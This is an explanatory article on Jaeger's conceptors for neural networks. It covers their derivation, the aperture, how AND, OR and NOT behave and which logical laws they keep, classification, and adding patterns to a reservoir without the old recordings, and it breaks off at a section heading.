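# Conceptor AND, OR and NOT: combining, negating and removing learned patterns in neural networks, compared with concept erasure and unlearning

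## What is a conceptor?

A conceptor is a matrix that describes a neural network's activity while the network handles one particular pattern. It records which directions of the activity the pattern uses, and how strongly. Multiplying the activity by a conceptor keeps what is typical of the pattern and damps the rest. Herbert Jaeger introduced conceptors and used them in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (2014) to make a single network store several time-varying patterns and replay any one of them on command. Researchers have since applied conceptors to word vectors and language models.

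Conceptors are appealing partly because they can be combined through operations that resemble the logical AND, OR and NOT. If a conceptor keeps a pattern, its negation should remove that pattern, so NOT looks like a way to remove things a network has learned. It is less clear whether NOT removes them in a way that other people can check. Two other techniques have similar aims. Concept erasure edits the network's activity so that nobody can predict a chosen attribute from it. Unlearning changes the network's weights so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material.

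### Activations, directions and variance

When a neural network processes an input, a layer holds a list of N numbers called the activation x, which is a point in N-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector u of length 1. The product u'x, where the prime turns a column of numbers into a row, measures how far the activation extends along u. A direction usually mixes many neurons.

The variance of a pattern along u is the average of (u'x)² over the activations x collected while the network handles that pattern. The correlation matrix R = E[xx'], where E stands for the average, gives the variance along any u as u'Ru. R has N eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and its eigenvalues λ are the variances along them. *Conceptors*, an informal introduction (Jaeger, 2014), describes the activations as a cloud and R as the ellipsoid that fits it, with long axes in directions where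 the pattern varies a lot and short ones where it hardly varies.

"Variance" is slightly loose here, since Jaeger does not subtract the mean first. If a pattern holds the activation close to 3 along some direction, the uncentred R has a value near 9 there, while a centred one has a value near 0. Some later work does centre. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) subtracts the mean activation, filters only the deviation from it, and adds the mean back, so the filter leaves the pattern's average activation unchanged.

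### The reservoir

Jaeger developed conceptors for a reservoir, which is a recurrent network (one whose activation feeds back into itself) with random connections. At each time step n the activation changes by the rule

x(n+1) = tanh(W x(n) + W_in p(n+1) + b)

where p is the input signal, W holds the connections among the neurons, W_in the connections from the input, and b is a constant offset. The function tanh squashes every value into the range between −1 and 1. A readout y = W_out x turns the activation back into a signal.

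A reservoir is trained by ordinary linear regression, but it is a nonlinear system because every update passes through a tanh. This nonlinearity is the reason for using a reservoir. Martinuzzi and Kantz (2026), in *Storage and selection of multiple chaotic attractors in minimal reservoir computers*, describe the reservoir's role as a nonlinear expansion of the data, after which a linear readout suffices. Only the readout and the conceptor are linear. When a conceptor sits inside the update loop, its output goes through W and tanh again at the next step, so the filtered network as a whole is still nonlinear.

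Different inputs produce differently shaped clouds of reservoir states. Jaeger drove a 100-neuron reservoir with two sine waves of slightly different period (about 8.8 and 9.8 steps) and with two similar random patterns that repeat every five steps. Under each five-step pattern, the reservoir cycles through five states, so the cloud occupies exactly five directions. The sine waves produce clouds that extend in all 100 directions, but the variance drops off roughly exponentially across them, and a few directions account for nearly all of it.

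An ordinary projection keeps some directions whole and deletes the others. Each sine wave uses all 100 directions, so projecting onto every direction it uses filters nothing, and any cut-off that keeps fewer is arbitrary. Jaeger wanted a matrix that weights each direction by how much the pattern uses it, with one setting to control the weighting.

### The derivation

The conceptor is the matrix C that minimises the cost

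E‖x − Cx‖² + α⁻²‖C‖²

where ‖C‖² is the sum of the squared entries of C, and α is a positive number that Jaeger calls the aperture. The first term penalises any change that C makes to the pattern's activations; by itself it would make C the identity matrix I, which changes nothing. The second term penalises large entries and by itself would make C zero. Jaeger's summary of the compromise is that a conceptor is "a regularized identity map".

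Solving for C takes three lines. The first term equals the trace of (I − C)R(I − C)'. Differentiating the whole cost with respect to C gives −2(I − C)R + 2α⁻²C. Setting this to zero gives C(R + α⁻²I) = R, and hence

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

The inverse exists because R has no negative eigenvalues and α⁻² is positive. The minimum is unique because the loss is quadratic in the entries of C and curves upward in every direction.

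C has the same eigenvectors as R, so one can also treat each of these directions separately. Multiplying a direction of variance λ by a factor c costs (1 − c)²λ + α⁻²c², and the cheapest factor is

c = λ/(λ + α⁻²)

A direction whose variance equals α⁻² is therefore scaled by one half. Directions with much more variance pass almost unchanged, and directions with much less are almost removed. Jaeger (2017), in *Using Conceptors to Manage Neural Long-Term Memories for Temporal Patterns*, points out that the conceptor's loss function is closely related to that of a network trained to clean up activations corrupted by random noise of variance α⁻². In this interpretation, the filter shrinks a direction more when the noise there is larger relative to the signal.

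Take a toy layer with two numbers and R = diag(4, 0.25), so that the pattern has variance 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. (A two-neuron reservoir could not produce this, since tanh keeps its activations below 1 in size, but the layers of a language model have no such limit.)

| Aperture α | α⁻² | Factor where λ = 4 | Factor where λ = 0.25 | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
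| 0.1 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

At α = 1 the conceptor clearly separates the two directions. At α = 10 it is close to the identity and hardly filters, while at α = 0.1 it suppresses nearly everything, including the pattern.

### Aperture, quota, hard and soft

The name "aperture" comes from photography. Changing α has the same effect as multiplying all activations by α, which multiplies their variance by α², much as the light reaching the film grows with the square of the lens opening. A value of α can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the activations, because the filter depends on the product α²λ. Jaeger's reservoirs often needed apertures in the hundreds. Razdan and Balamurugan worked with language models at α = 0.05, where α⁻² is 400. They took this setting from earlier work on a different model and did not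 tune it. Across 21 conceptors the largest eigenvalue was 0.17, so each conceptor kept at most 17 percent of the activation in any direction, and its negation kept at least 83 percent.

The aperture can be changed without the original data. Given a conceptor C, the formula C(C + γ⁻²(I − C))⁻¹ gives the conceptor whose aperture is γ times larger. Eigenvalues of exactly 0 or 1 stay the same. Jaeger calls a conceptor hard if all its eigenvalues are 0 or 1, which makes it an ordinary projection, and soft if any lie in between. A conceptor computed from finite data at a finite aperture has only eigenvalues below 1, so it is soft unless it is zero. As the aperture α grows without limit, the conceptor approaches the hard projection onto the space spanned by the pattern's states.

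The mean of the eigenvalues is the quota, shown in the last column of the table. Jaeger reads it as the fraction of the network's space that a pattern claims. In language models, *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) computed the quota at every layer for concepts such as sentiment and compared it with how well a classifier could detect the concept at that layer. The correlation reached 0.96, but fell to 0.07 on a clinical depression dataset where classifiers did little better than chance at any layer. In the table, the same R gives a quota of 0.02, 0.5 or 0.98 depending on the aperture, so quotas should be compared only at the same aperture. The language model study used α = 10 throughout that comparison.

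How should one choose α? Jaeger offers two rules of thumb.

- The first uses the attenuation, the fraction of the signal's energy that the conceptor removes while the network runs: E‖z − x‖²/E‖z‖², with z the activation before the filter and x the activation after it. As the aperture grows, the attenuation falls into a trough, and the bottom of the trough marks a good value.
- The second looks for the aperture at which ‖C‖² changes fastest as log α increases. It needs only the matrix and no trial run. For R = diag(4, 0.25) it gives α of about 2.4, where the two factors are 0.96 and 0.59.

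In Jaeger's examples, both rules gave apertures close to those that reproduced the patterns best, although the second rule's apertures were slightly too small for the five-step patterns. Jaeger calls the rules purely heuristic and mentions trying dozens of alternatives, some of which worked equally well. There is no general theory of the right aperture because the right choice depends on the task.

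In the 2017 paper, Jaeger stored fifteen human movements, including a waltz, a cartwheel and a boxing jab, in a 600-neuron reservoir and used α = 10 for nearly all of them. At that setting, the reservoir reproduced the jab as mild legwork with no punches, and restoring the punches took α = 20. A conceptor ranks directions by variance, and the component that makes a movement recognisable can have rather little variance.

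### Calling up one pattern out of several

To replay a pattern, the network first has to store it. In a classical reservoir, training changes only the readout, but Jaeger's procedure also recomputes the weights W. It drives the random network with each pattern in turn, records the activations, and uses linear regression to find new weights W such that W x(n) approximates what the old weights and the input produced together. After this "loading", the network can in principle continue any of the patterns without input.

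In practice a network with several loaded patterns does something unpredictable when it runs freely. Jaeger compares loading to driving a vehicle across desert sand. Every pattern leaves a track, the tracks cross, and a vehicle that is supposed to follow one of them has no way to tell where to turn. Inserting the conceptor C of the wanted pattern settles the matter:

x(n+1) = C tanh(W x(n) + b)

At every step the filter passes the components that belong to the wanted pattern and damps those that belong only to the others. With the four patterns from the 100-neuron reservoir, this was enough to distinguish even the nearly identical ones, with mean square errors between 0.000014 and 0.004.

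A harder test used chaotic attractors. A chaotic system never repeats itself, and tiny differences in its state grow quickly, yet its path stays within a characteristic shape, the attractor. Jaeger loaded a 500-neuron reservoir with four examples (the Lorenz, Rössler, Mackey-Glass and Hénon attractors), using 2,000 recorded steps of each. The network used the same weights for all four, and only the conceptor in the loop determined which one it produced. For the Lorenz attractor, Jaeger tried five apertures between 11 and about 14,400. The smallest gave an impoverished pattern, the largest gave an over-excited one, and a value around 400 gave a good likeness. The network reproduced the other three attractors well at apertures between 630 and 1,000.

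Jaeger judged by eye that the plotted attractors matched well, and used no numerical measure of the match. The demonstration therefore supports the claim that conceptors can select among stored chaotic patterns, but gives little evidence of how exactly they reproduce those patterns. Selection is still an achievement, because storing several attractors does not guarantee it. Martinuzzi and Kantz trained ten very simple reservoir designs, without conceptors, on all 28 pairs from eight chaotic systems. The designs could hold both attractors of a pair, but mostly failed to switch between them on an external cue.

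A language model needs no loading step because it has already learned its patterns in training. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues collect activations from 200 sentences that express a concept, compute C with the same formula, and apply it at a chosen layer while the model generates text. The filtered activation then passes to the later layers instead of returning to the same one.

A conceptor summarises the activity in its data without comparing those data with any others, so the choice of sentences determines what the matrix describes. For sentiment in two Gemma models, the ten leading directions of positive and negative sentences together captured at least 95 percent of the difference between the average positive and the average negative activation, while the ten leading directions of either group alone captured about 10 percent. Negating a conceptor computed only from positive sentences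 therefore mostly damps whatever is prominent in those sentences, including much that negative sentences share.

### What "removing a pattern" can mean

Suppose that someone wants the Lorenz attractor gone from the 500-neuron reservoir.

Discarding a pattern's conceptor removes the filter that called the pattern up, but the network's weights W are unchanged and still store the pattern. A short cue may be enough to recover it. In one experiment, Jaeger loaded five patterns into 200 neurons, kept no conceptors, and played the network 30 steps of a pattern. A rough conceptor formed during the cue and kept adapting afterwards. The average error of the replayed pattern, relative to the pattern's own spread, fell from about 0.4 just after the cue to about 0.08. *Basin Geometry and Reliable Recall of Dynamical Memories in Reservoir Computing* (2026) reports that cues also work in other reservoir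 memories, with reliable recall of several attractors once the cue exceeds a short minimum duration.

They could instead use NOT to filter the pattern out of the activations. The negated conceptor is I − C, and it multiplies a direction of variance λ by 1/(1 + α²λ). In the toy layer at α = 1, this leaves 0.2 of the strong direction and 0.8 of the weak one. At α = 10 it leaves about 0.002 and 0.04. The factor never reaches zero at a finite aperture, so the filter is invertible, as Razdan and Balamurugan note. It shrinks directions without deleting them, and a later computation can in principle scale them back up. Negating a hard conceptor, however, does delete the directions it covers. Neither kind of filter changes the weights, so anyone who can remove the filter can recover the original network.

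The strongest option is to change the weights that produce the pattern, which conceptors do not do by themselves. Jaeger lists properties that a neural memory might have, including "erasibility", the ability to delete a chosen item and free its space, and states that conceptors provide neither this nor gradual forgetting. A simple but wasteful workaround for a reservoir is to start again from the original random weights and reload only the patterns to be kept. For example, someone who still has those weights and the recordings of the Rössler, Mackey-Glass and Hénon signals can load those three and leave out the Lorenz attractor.

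## How are AND, OR and NOT defined, and which laws of logic do they obey?

Jaeger first defines each operation on data, then derives a formula that uses only the conceptors, so it still works if the original recordings are no longer available. The two forms are equivalent because a conceptor C determines its correlation matrix R. At aperture 1, C = R(R + I)⁻¹, so R = C(I − C)⁻¹. For example, if C multiplies a direction by 0.8, the pattern's variance in that direction is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

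### From data to formulas

Take two patterns with correlation matrices R and Q, and let C and B be their conceptors at aperture 1.

OR adds the two matrices, so C ∨ B is the conceptor that belongs to R + Q:

C ∨ B = (R + Q)(R + Q + I)⁻¹

Jaeger describes this as merging two sets of data, which is nearly right, except that pooling two equally large sets of activations gives the average of R and Q, or half their sum. To compute OR without the data, one substitutes C(I − C)⁻¹ for R and B(I − B)⁻¹ for Q.

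NOT inverts the correlation matrix. R⁻¹ has the same eigenvectors as R, but a direction of variance 4 now has variance 0.25, and the other way round. The conceptor of R⁻¹ is R⁻¹(R⁻¹ + I)⁻¹, which simplifies to (R + I)⁻¹. Adding C to this gives (R + I)(R + I)⁻¹, which is the identity, and hence

¬C = I − C

If C is computed from sentences about orchids, ¬C keeps the directions in which those sentences produce little activation, including directions that no input activates. ¬C is not an estimate of how the network handles other topics, such as roses or tax law, because R⁻¹ describes data that no network produced.

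AND follows from de Morgan's law, the rule of ordinary logic by which "P and Q" means the same as "not (not-P or not-Q)". Inverting R and Q, adding the results and inverting again gives the matrix (R⁻¹ + Q⁻¹)⁻¹. Its conceptor is (R⁻¹ + Q⁻¹ + I)⁻¹. Since C⁻¹ = I + R⁻¹ and B⁻¹ = I + Q⁻¹, this becomes

C ∧ B = (C⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

The LessWrong forum post *A conceptor by any other name* interprets OR as pooling samples and AND as multiplying probability densities. Multiplying two Gaussian densities centred on zero adds their precisions (the inverses of their variances), which corresponds to R⁻¹ + Q⁻¹. Variances therefore add under OR like resistances in series, and combine under AND like resistances in parallel. The combined variance under AND is always below the smaller of the two, so AND keeps a direction only if both patterns vary substantially along it.

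### A worked example

The toy layer's first pattern has R = diag(4, 0.25), and a second pattern uses the same two directions with the values swapped, so Q = diag(0.25, 4).

| Conceptor | Variances behind it | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4 and 0.25 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| B | 0.25 and 4 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| ¬C | 0.25 and 4 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| C ∨ B | 4.25 and 4.25 | 0.81 and 0.81 |
| C ∧ B | 0.24 and 0.24 | 0.19 and 0.19 |
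| C ∨ C | 8 and 0.5 | 0.89 and 0.33 |
| C ∧ C | 2 and 0.125 | 0.67 and 0.11 |

The results for C ∨ B and C ∧ B look sensible, because at least one of the patterns accounts for a lot of variance in each direction, and they have little variance in common.

But B is also the negation of C. In ordinary logic "P and not-P" is false whatever P is, and the corresponding matrix would be zero. C ∧ ¬C instead keeps 19 percent of any input, and C ∨ ¬C, which should be the identity, keeps only 81 percent, because the pattern uses both directions to some degree and so C and ¬C each keep part of both. In a direction with factor c, C ∧ ¬C keeps a fraction c(1 − c)/(1 − c(1 − c)). This fraction is largest at c = 0.5, where it is one third, and falls to zero as c approaches 0 or 1, so for a hard conceptor it is zero in every direction.

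The last two rows of the table show another departure from logic. In ordinary logic, "P or P" is equivalent to "P", a property called idempotence. Conceptor OR adds R to itself, which doubles every variance. Jaeger states the rules as C ∨ C = φ(C, √2) and C ∧ C = φ(C, 1/√2), where φ(C, γ) is the conceptor whose aperture is γ times that of C. Repeating OR therefore widens the aperture, and repeating AND narrows it. Combining a hundred copies of C by OR raises the weak direction's factor from 0.2 to 0.96, although the data contain nothing new.

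Strock, Rougier and Hinaut (2020) fixed this in *Transfer between long-term and short-term memory using Conceptors*, which models working memory in a 1,000-neuron reservoir and stores each remembered value as a conceptor. They replaced the sum R + Q in OR with a weighted average. If the weights are proportional to the number of activations used to compute each matrix, this average is exactly the correlation matrix of the pooled data. With equal weights, AND becomes (½C⁻¹ + ½B⁻¹)⁻¹, the harmonic mean of the two conceptors. Both C ∨ C and C ∧ C then equal C, as they should. In the example, C ∨ B falls to 0.68 and C ∧ B rises to 0.32. They add that the original OR is their equal-weight version with its aperture enlarged by a factor of 2. By their own formula for changing apertures, the factor should be √2, because the formula squares the aperture.

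With equal weights, the repair creates two problems. Combining C with the zero conceptor by OR no longer gives back C, because it halves R, which turns the factors 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.67 and 0.11. The result also depends on grouping, because joining two patterns and then a third gives the third pattern half the weight and the first two a quarter each. Keeping a count of the activations behind each conceptor and weighting by those counts avoids both problems. Jaeger uses the same weighting to update a conceptor with new data when the old data are no longer available.

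### Conceptors with zero eigenvalues

The formula for AND contains C⁻¹, which does not exist if C has an eigenvalue of zero. Conceptors with zero eigenvalues are common. The five-step patterns produce them, and in a layer with thousands of neurons, a conceptor computed from 200 sentences has at most 200 nonzero eigenvalues, so the rest are zero.

Jaeger's solution is to replace every zero eigenvalue by a small number δ, compute AND as usual, and let δ shrink to zero. The limit always exists and equals

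C ∧ B = (P(C† + B† − I)P)†

Here C† is the pseudoinverse of C, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zero eigenvalues at zero. P is the hard projection onto the intersection of the ranges of C and B, where the range of a matrix is the set of all vectors it can output. If neither matrix has a zero eigenvalue, P is the identity and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The definition of NOT doesn't change, since I − C exists for every C, and OR is defined from AND and NOT as ¬(¬C ∧ ¬B).

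With these definitions, the operations treat ranges and null spaces in a regular way. (The null space is the set of vectors that a matrix maps to zero.)

- The range of C ∧ B is the intersection of the two ranges. Its null space is everything one can build by adding vectors from the two null spaces.
- The range of C ∨ B is everything one can build by adding vectors from the two ranges. Its null space is the intersection of the two null spaces.
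- The null space of ¬C contains exactly the vectors that C passes unchanged.

A conceptor C computed at a finite aperture leaves no nonzero vector unchanged, so the range of its negation, ¬C, is the whole space. Combining another conceptor A with ¬C using AND therefore gives a conceptor with the same range as A.

The strict definition of AND keeps only directions that both conceptors share exactly. Suppose that C and B each keep a single direction with factor 0.8, and that the two directions are one degree apart. Their ranges are different lines that meet only at the origin, so C ∧ B is zero. If the lines coincided, C ∧ B would be 0.67 along the common line. Replacing the zero eigenvalues with a small positive floor smooths this jump, but the result then depends heavily on the size of the floor. With a floor of 0.01, AND keeps 0.66 along the line midway between the two, but with a floor of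 one millionth it keeps less than 0.01.

Two sets of 200 activations in a layer of more than 400 neurons will almost never share a direction exactly, so the strict AND of their conceptors is the zero matrix. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fit conceptors on 200 sentences and give the AND formula with ordinary inverses, which do not exist in this case, so anyone who implements it has to choose a tolerance or a floor. Jaeger recommends using pseudoinverses with an appropriate numerical tolerance unless both matrices are sure to be far from singular.

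### Which laws survive

| Law | Soft conceptors | Hard conceptors |
|---|---|---|
| De Morgan: C ∧ B = ¬(¬C ∨ ¬B), and the same with ∧ and ∨ exchanged | holds | holds |
| Commutativity: C ∨ B = B ∨ C, likewise for ∧ | holds | holds |
| Associativity: (C ∨ B) ∨ D = C ∨ (B ∨ D), likewise for ∧ | holds | holds |
| Double negation: ¬¬C = C | holds | holds |
| Zero and identity: C ∨ 0 = C, C ∧ I = C, C ∨ I = I, C ∧ 0 = 0 | holds | holds |
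| Idempotence: C ∨ C = C, C ∧ C = C | fails | holds |
| Contradiction and excluded middle: C ∧ ¬C = 0, C ∨ ¬C = I | fails | holds |
| Absorption: C ∧ (C ∨ B) = C, C ∨ (C ∧ B) = C | fails | holds |
| Distributivity: D ∧ (C ∨ B) = (D ∧ C) ∨ (D ∧ B) | fails | fails |

Associativity is perhaps the most useful law, because it lets us combine many patterns with OR one at a time, in any order, without revisiting earlier ones.

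Absorption fails because AND with a soft conceptor almost always reduces the other conceptor. In the worked example, C ∨ B has the factor 0.81 in the first direction, and combining it with C by AND gives 0.67, where absorption requires 0.8. Jaeger proves that AND with a second conceptor leaves C unchanged only if the second one passes the whole range of C unchanged, which no soft conceptor computed from data does. As a weaker substitute, for any C and B there is a third conceptor that gives C when combined with C ∨ B by AND, but computing it requires knowing C.

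For hard conceptors, NOT gives the orthogonal complement of a subspace, AND gives the intersection of two subspaces, and OR gives their combined span, as *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) restates. For soft conceptors, the result also depends on how strongly each one keeps its directions. The same paper defines the overlap of two k-dimensional subspaces as the average squared cosine of the angles between them, which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. This overlap equals the average share of squared length that vectors in one subspace lose when a hard NOT projects out the other. The earlier steering study measured an overlap of about 0.19 between the ten leading directions for sentiment and the ten for political leaning, so a hard removal of the sentiment directions would remove about 19 percent of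 the political directions' squared length on average.

### Three lines in a plane

Jaeger writes that many laws of Boolean algebra carry over to conceptors, and that for hard conceptors "the preservation is exact". Idempotence, contradiction and absorption do hold exactly for hard conceptors and fail only for soft ones. Distributivity, however, can fail even for hard conceptors. If A, B and C project onto three different lines through the origin of a plane, then A AND (B OR C) equals A, but (A AND B) OR (A AND C) is zero.

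Let H be the horizontal line, V the vertical line and D the diagonal between them, each treated as a hard conceptor. H ∨ V is the span of the two lines, which is the whole plane, so D ∧ (H ∨ V) = D. But D meets each of the other lines only at the origin, so D ∧ H = 0 and D ∧ V = 0. Hence (D ∧ H) ∨ (D ∧ V) = 0, not D.

The problem comes from OR, which takes the span of two lines rather than their union. The span contains both lines and every mixture of them, including directions that neither pattern uses by itself. A filter that allows "horizontal or vertical" therefore also allows the diagonal, which is not in the union.

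Hard conceptors that all share the same eigenvectors obey all the laws of Boolean logic, because each one either fully includes or fully excludes each eigenvector's direction. Soft conceptors do not obey all these laws, even when they share eigenvectors. For example, suppose B, C and D all have the factor 0.5 in a single direction, so that each variance is 1. The distributive law fails because D ∧ (C ∨ B) has the factor 0.4, whereas (D ∧ C) ∨ (D ∧ B) has 0.5.

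AND, OR and NOT on conceptors do not form a full Boolean algebra, because a Boolean algebra must be distributive and they are not. Simplifying a long conceptor expression by the rules of ordinary logic may therefore produce a different filter. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues overstate the case when they call the operations a "full Boolean algebra" in their steering paper, and *A conceptor by any other name* makes the same correction.

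The logic of hard conceptors dates from 1936, when Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann's *The Logic of Quantum Mechanics* represented statements about a quantum system as subspaces, with intersection for AND, span for OR and the orthogonal complement for NOT. They found that distributivity fails for such statements and proposed a weaker law, now called the modular law: A ∨ (B ∧ D) = (A ∨ B) ∧ D whenever A lies inside D. Hard conceptors obey this law because all subspaces of a finite-dimensional space do. Soft conceptors also have a counterpart in quantum theory. *A conceptor by any other name* points out that "effects", the operators that describe measurements yielding only partial information, are matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, as soft conceptors are.

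Dominic Widdows brought the logic of subspaces to word vectors in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval* (2003). A word vector is a list of numbers that places a word near others with similar uses. For two such vectors a and b, Widdows defined

a NOT b = a − (a'b / b'b) b

which subtracts from a its component along b. In newspaper text the nearest neighbours of "suit" were mostly legal terms. The neighbours of "suit NOT lawsuit" were words such as "pants", "shirt" and "jacket". To exclude several words at once, Widdows removed their whole span, which amounts to negating their OR.

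This applies the hard negation of the line through b to the vector a. A conceptor would represent the unwanted concept by the spread of many activations instead of by one vector.

### "More abstract than"

Logic also orders concepts by generality. "Flower" is more abstract than "orchid" because every orchid is a flower. Jaeger proposes a counterpart for conceptors using the Löwner order, a standard way to compare symmetric matrices, in which A ≤ B if B − A has no negative eigenvalue. If conceptors A and B have the same aperture, A ≤ B means that the pattern behind B has at least as much variance in every direction as the pattern behind A.

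Jaeger proves that A ≤ B holds exactly when some conceptor D gives A ∨ D = B, and also exactly when some conceptor D gives B ∧ D = A. Adding alternatives with OR therefore moves up the order to more abstract conceptors, and adding requirements with AND moves down to more specific ones. The zero matrix is at the bottom and the identity is at the top. Negation reverses the order, just as "not a flower" is a narrower description than "not an orchid".

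Many pairs of conceptors are not comparable. In the worked example, C keeps more of the first direction than ¬C does and less of the second, so neither is more abstract than the other. Both lie below C ∨ ¬C. For hard conceptors, one lies below another exactly when its subspace is contained in the other's.

A conceptor higher in the order is not necessarily more "abstract" in the usual sense, because enlarging its aperture α also moves it up. For example, changing α from 1 to 10 moves a conceptor for orchids up the order, even though it contains no new information about other flowers. The comparison is informative only between conceptors with the same aperture, and even then it compares variances rather than meanings.

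### Negation inverts the aperture

OR and AND respect a common aperture. Widening both inputs by a factor γ has the same effect as widening the result by γ:

φ(C, γ) ∨ φ(B, γ) = φ(C ∨ B, γ), and the same with ∧

NOT behaves differently. Jaeger's rule is

¬φ(C, γ) = φ(¬C, 1/γ)

This follows from the ratio c/(1 − c) for one direction, which equals α²λ for a conceptor with aperture α. Changing the aperture by a factor of γ multiplies the ratio by γ², and negation inverts the ratio because it swaps c and 1 − c. Widening a conceptor therefore makes its negation keep less, dividing the negated ratio by γ², which is the same as negating first and then narrowing by the same factor.

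This rule affects the formula for NOT in terms of data. At aperture 1 the negated conceptor is R⁻¹(R⁻¹ + I)⁻¹. For a general aperture the correct version is R⁻¹(R⁻¹ + α²I)⁻¹, with α² where the definition of a conceptor has α⁻². Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, print R⁻¹(R⁻¹ + α⁻²I)⁻¹, and the formula is still there in the fourth version of their paper. They also print ¬C = I − C directly after it. The two expressions agree only at α = 1. For a direction of variance 1 they give these factors:

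| Aperture α | I − C | R⁻¹(R⁻¹ + α⁻²I)⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.9901 |

At α = 0.05, an aperture that Postmus and Abreu used for the language model GPT-J, I − C leaves the direction almost unchanged, while the other formula removes almost all of it. I − C is correct because it follows from the definition of NOT, is defined for every conceptor even when R has no inverse, and matches the factor 1/(1 + α²λ) that Razdan and Balamurugan derive for their filter. The mistake is easy to make because most worked examples of the operations use aperture 1, where nobody would notice it. It would also be hard to detect from a model's output alone, since removing too much and removing too little can both produce text that looks somewhat changed.

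### Evidence for a class and against the others

The operations can be useful without filtering. Jaeger used them to recognise speakers from recordings of nine men pronouncing two successive Japanese vowels, training on 270 recordings and testing on 370.

Each recording, condensed to four time steps of 12 numbers, drives a random reservoir of only ten neurons. Joining the four reservoir states and the four inputs gives a vector z with 4 × (10 + 12) = 88 entries. The 30 training vectors of speaker j yield a conceptor C_j. The positive evidence that a new recording comes from speaker j is the number

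z'C_j z

which is large if z lies mostly in directions that speaker j uses. The operations supply a second conceptor, for "none of the other speakers":

D_j = ¬(C_1 ∨ … ∨ C_9, leaving out C_j)

The negative evidence is z'D_j z. Because NOT subtracts from the identity matrix, this equals the squared length of z minus the part that the other eight speakers together account for. Jaeger rescales each kind of evidence to between 0 and 1, averages the two, and chooses the speaker with the highest score.

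OR is not idempotent, so combining equal factors can give a larger one. If eight speakers all have the factor 0.5 in some direction, their OR has 0.89 there and its negation only 0.11. Jaeger therefore readjusted the apertures of the positive and negative conceptors separately, using the rule of choosing the aperture at which ‖C‖² changes fastest. This gave apertures of about 25 and 27.

Over 50 random reservoirs, classifying by positive evidence alone gave an average of 8.5 errors on the 370 test recordings, negative evidence alone gave 5.9, and the two combined gave 4.9. A carefully regularised linear classifier on the same vectors made 5.1 errors, so the basic method has no real advantage in accuracy. A refined version made 3.4 errors. It adds the test vector to each speaker's data in turn before computing the evidence, as though the recording came from that speaker. The best result from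 other researchers that Jaeger knew of was about 4 errors, and an earlier system of Jaeger's own, in which a thousand networks voted, made none.

The stronger argument for the method is that it is easy to extend. Adding a tenth speaker requires recordings of that speaker only. The new conceptor goes into the ORs used to compute the other speakers' negative evidence, which doesn't require the old recordings. Jaeger also suggests a class for unknown speakers, defined as the NOT of the OR of all known speakers' conceptors, but did not test it. Because of how NOT works, this class would favour any direction the known speakers leave free, whether or not real voices use it.

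Hu, Ishwarya and Loo (2015), in *Classify Images with Conceptor Network*, applied the same scheme to images. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a ten-neuron network on top of learned image features classified 97.49 percent of the test images correctly. That is close to other shallow networks of the time and below the 99 percent of deeper ones. In another experiment, they started with two of the hundred image classes in CIFAR-100 and added the rest one by one, and accuracy stayed stable. They also built broader classes without retraining, by using OR to combine the conceptors for orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips into one for flowers.

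Hu and colleagues' accuracy figures for colour photographs deserve more caution. They report 98.39 percent on CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with ten classes, after converting the images to greyscale and extracting features with a small network. The best competing system in their comparison reached 91.78 percent, and changing the classifier at the last step is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

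## Can one pattern be taken out of a network that stores several?

The speaker and image classifiers do not change the network's weights. To remove a speaker, one deletes that speaker's conceptor and recomputes the negative evidence for the others. A network that replays patterns is harder to edit because its weights store the patterns. Jaeger's method adds patterns to those weights one at a time, using OR to record the space already in use and NOT to find the space still free. Jaeger argues that this method cannot be reversed to remove a pattern.

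### Adding a pattern without the old recordings

The loading procedure described earlier fits new weights to all patterns at once. For incremental storage, Jaeger keeps the original random weights, written W*, and puts everything the network learns into a separate N × N matrix D, the input simulation matrix. Regression chooses D so that D x(n) approximates W_in p(n+1), which is what the input signal would have contributed at the next step. The network can then replay a pattern without input:

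x(n+1) = C tanh(W* x(n) + D x(n) + b)

In Jaeger's simulations this worked about as well as recomputing all the weights.

Suppose that D already covers m patterns, with conceptors C¹ to Cᵐ. Adding another takes four steps.

1. Drive the original network with the new pattern, record the activations x(n), and compute the conceptor Cᵐ⁺¹.
2. Take the used space A = C¹ ∨ … ∨ Cᵐ and negate it to get the free space F = ¬A = I − A.
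3. Find the increment ΔD that minimises the average of ‖W_in p(n+1) − D x(n) − ΔD F x(n)‖², plus a penalty ρ‖ΔD‖² on large entries.
4. Replace D with D + ΔD, and A with A ∨ Cᵐ⁺¹.

The readout weights are incremented in the same way. The procedure never needs the earlier recordings, because D and A contain everything it uses from them.

In step 3, the regression uses activations filtered by F to fit only the part of the signal that D does not already produce. If A is hard, F is zero on every activation of the earlier patterns. The penalty then sets ΔD to zero in those directions, so D + ΔD gives the same output as D for the earlier patterns. An activation of the new pattern splits into a part u in the used space and a part v in the free space. D acts on u, ΔD acts on v, and together they produce the required input.

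Jaeger warns that this does not store each pattern separately. A new pattern's activations usually extend into the used space, where the network relies on both those activations and the weights it learned for earlier patterns. The tenth pattern may therefore replay correctly only because of weights learned for the first nine. In the 2017 paper, Jaeger calls this property "differential extension", meaning that a memory stores only what is new about an item, and notes that none of the other neural memories discussed there has it.

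### Sixteen patterns in a hundred neurons

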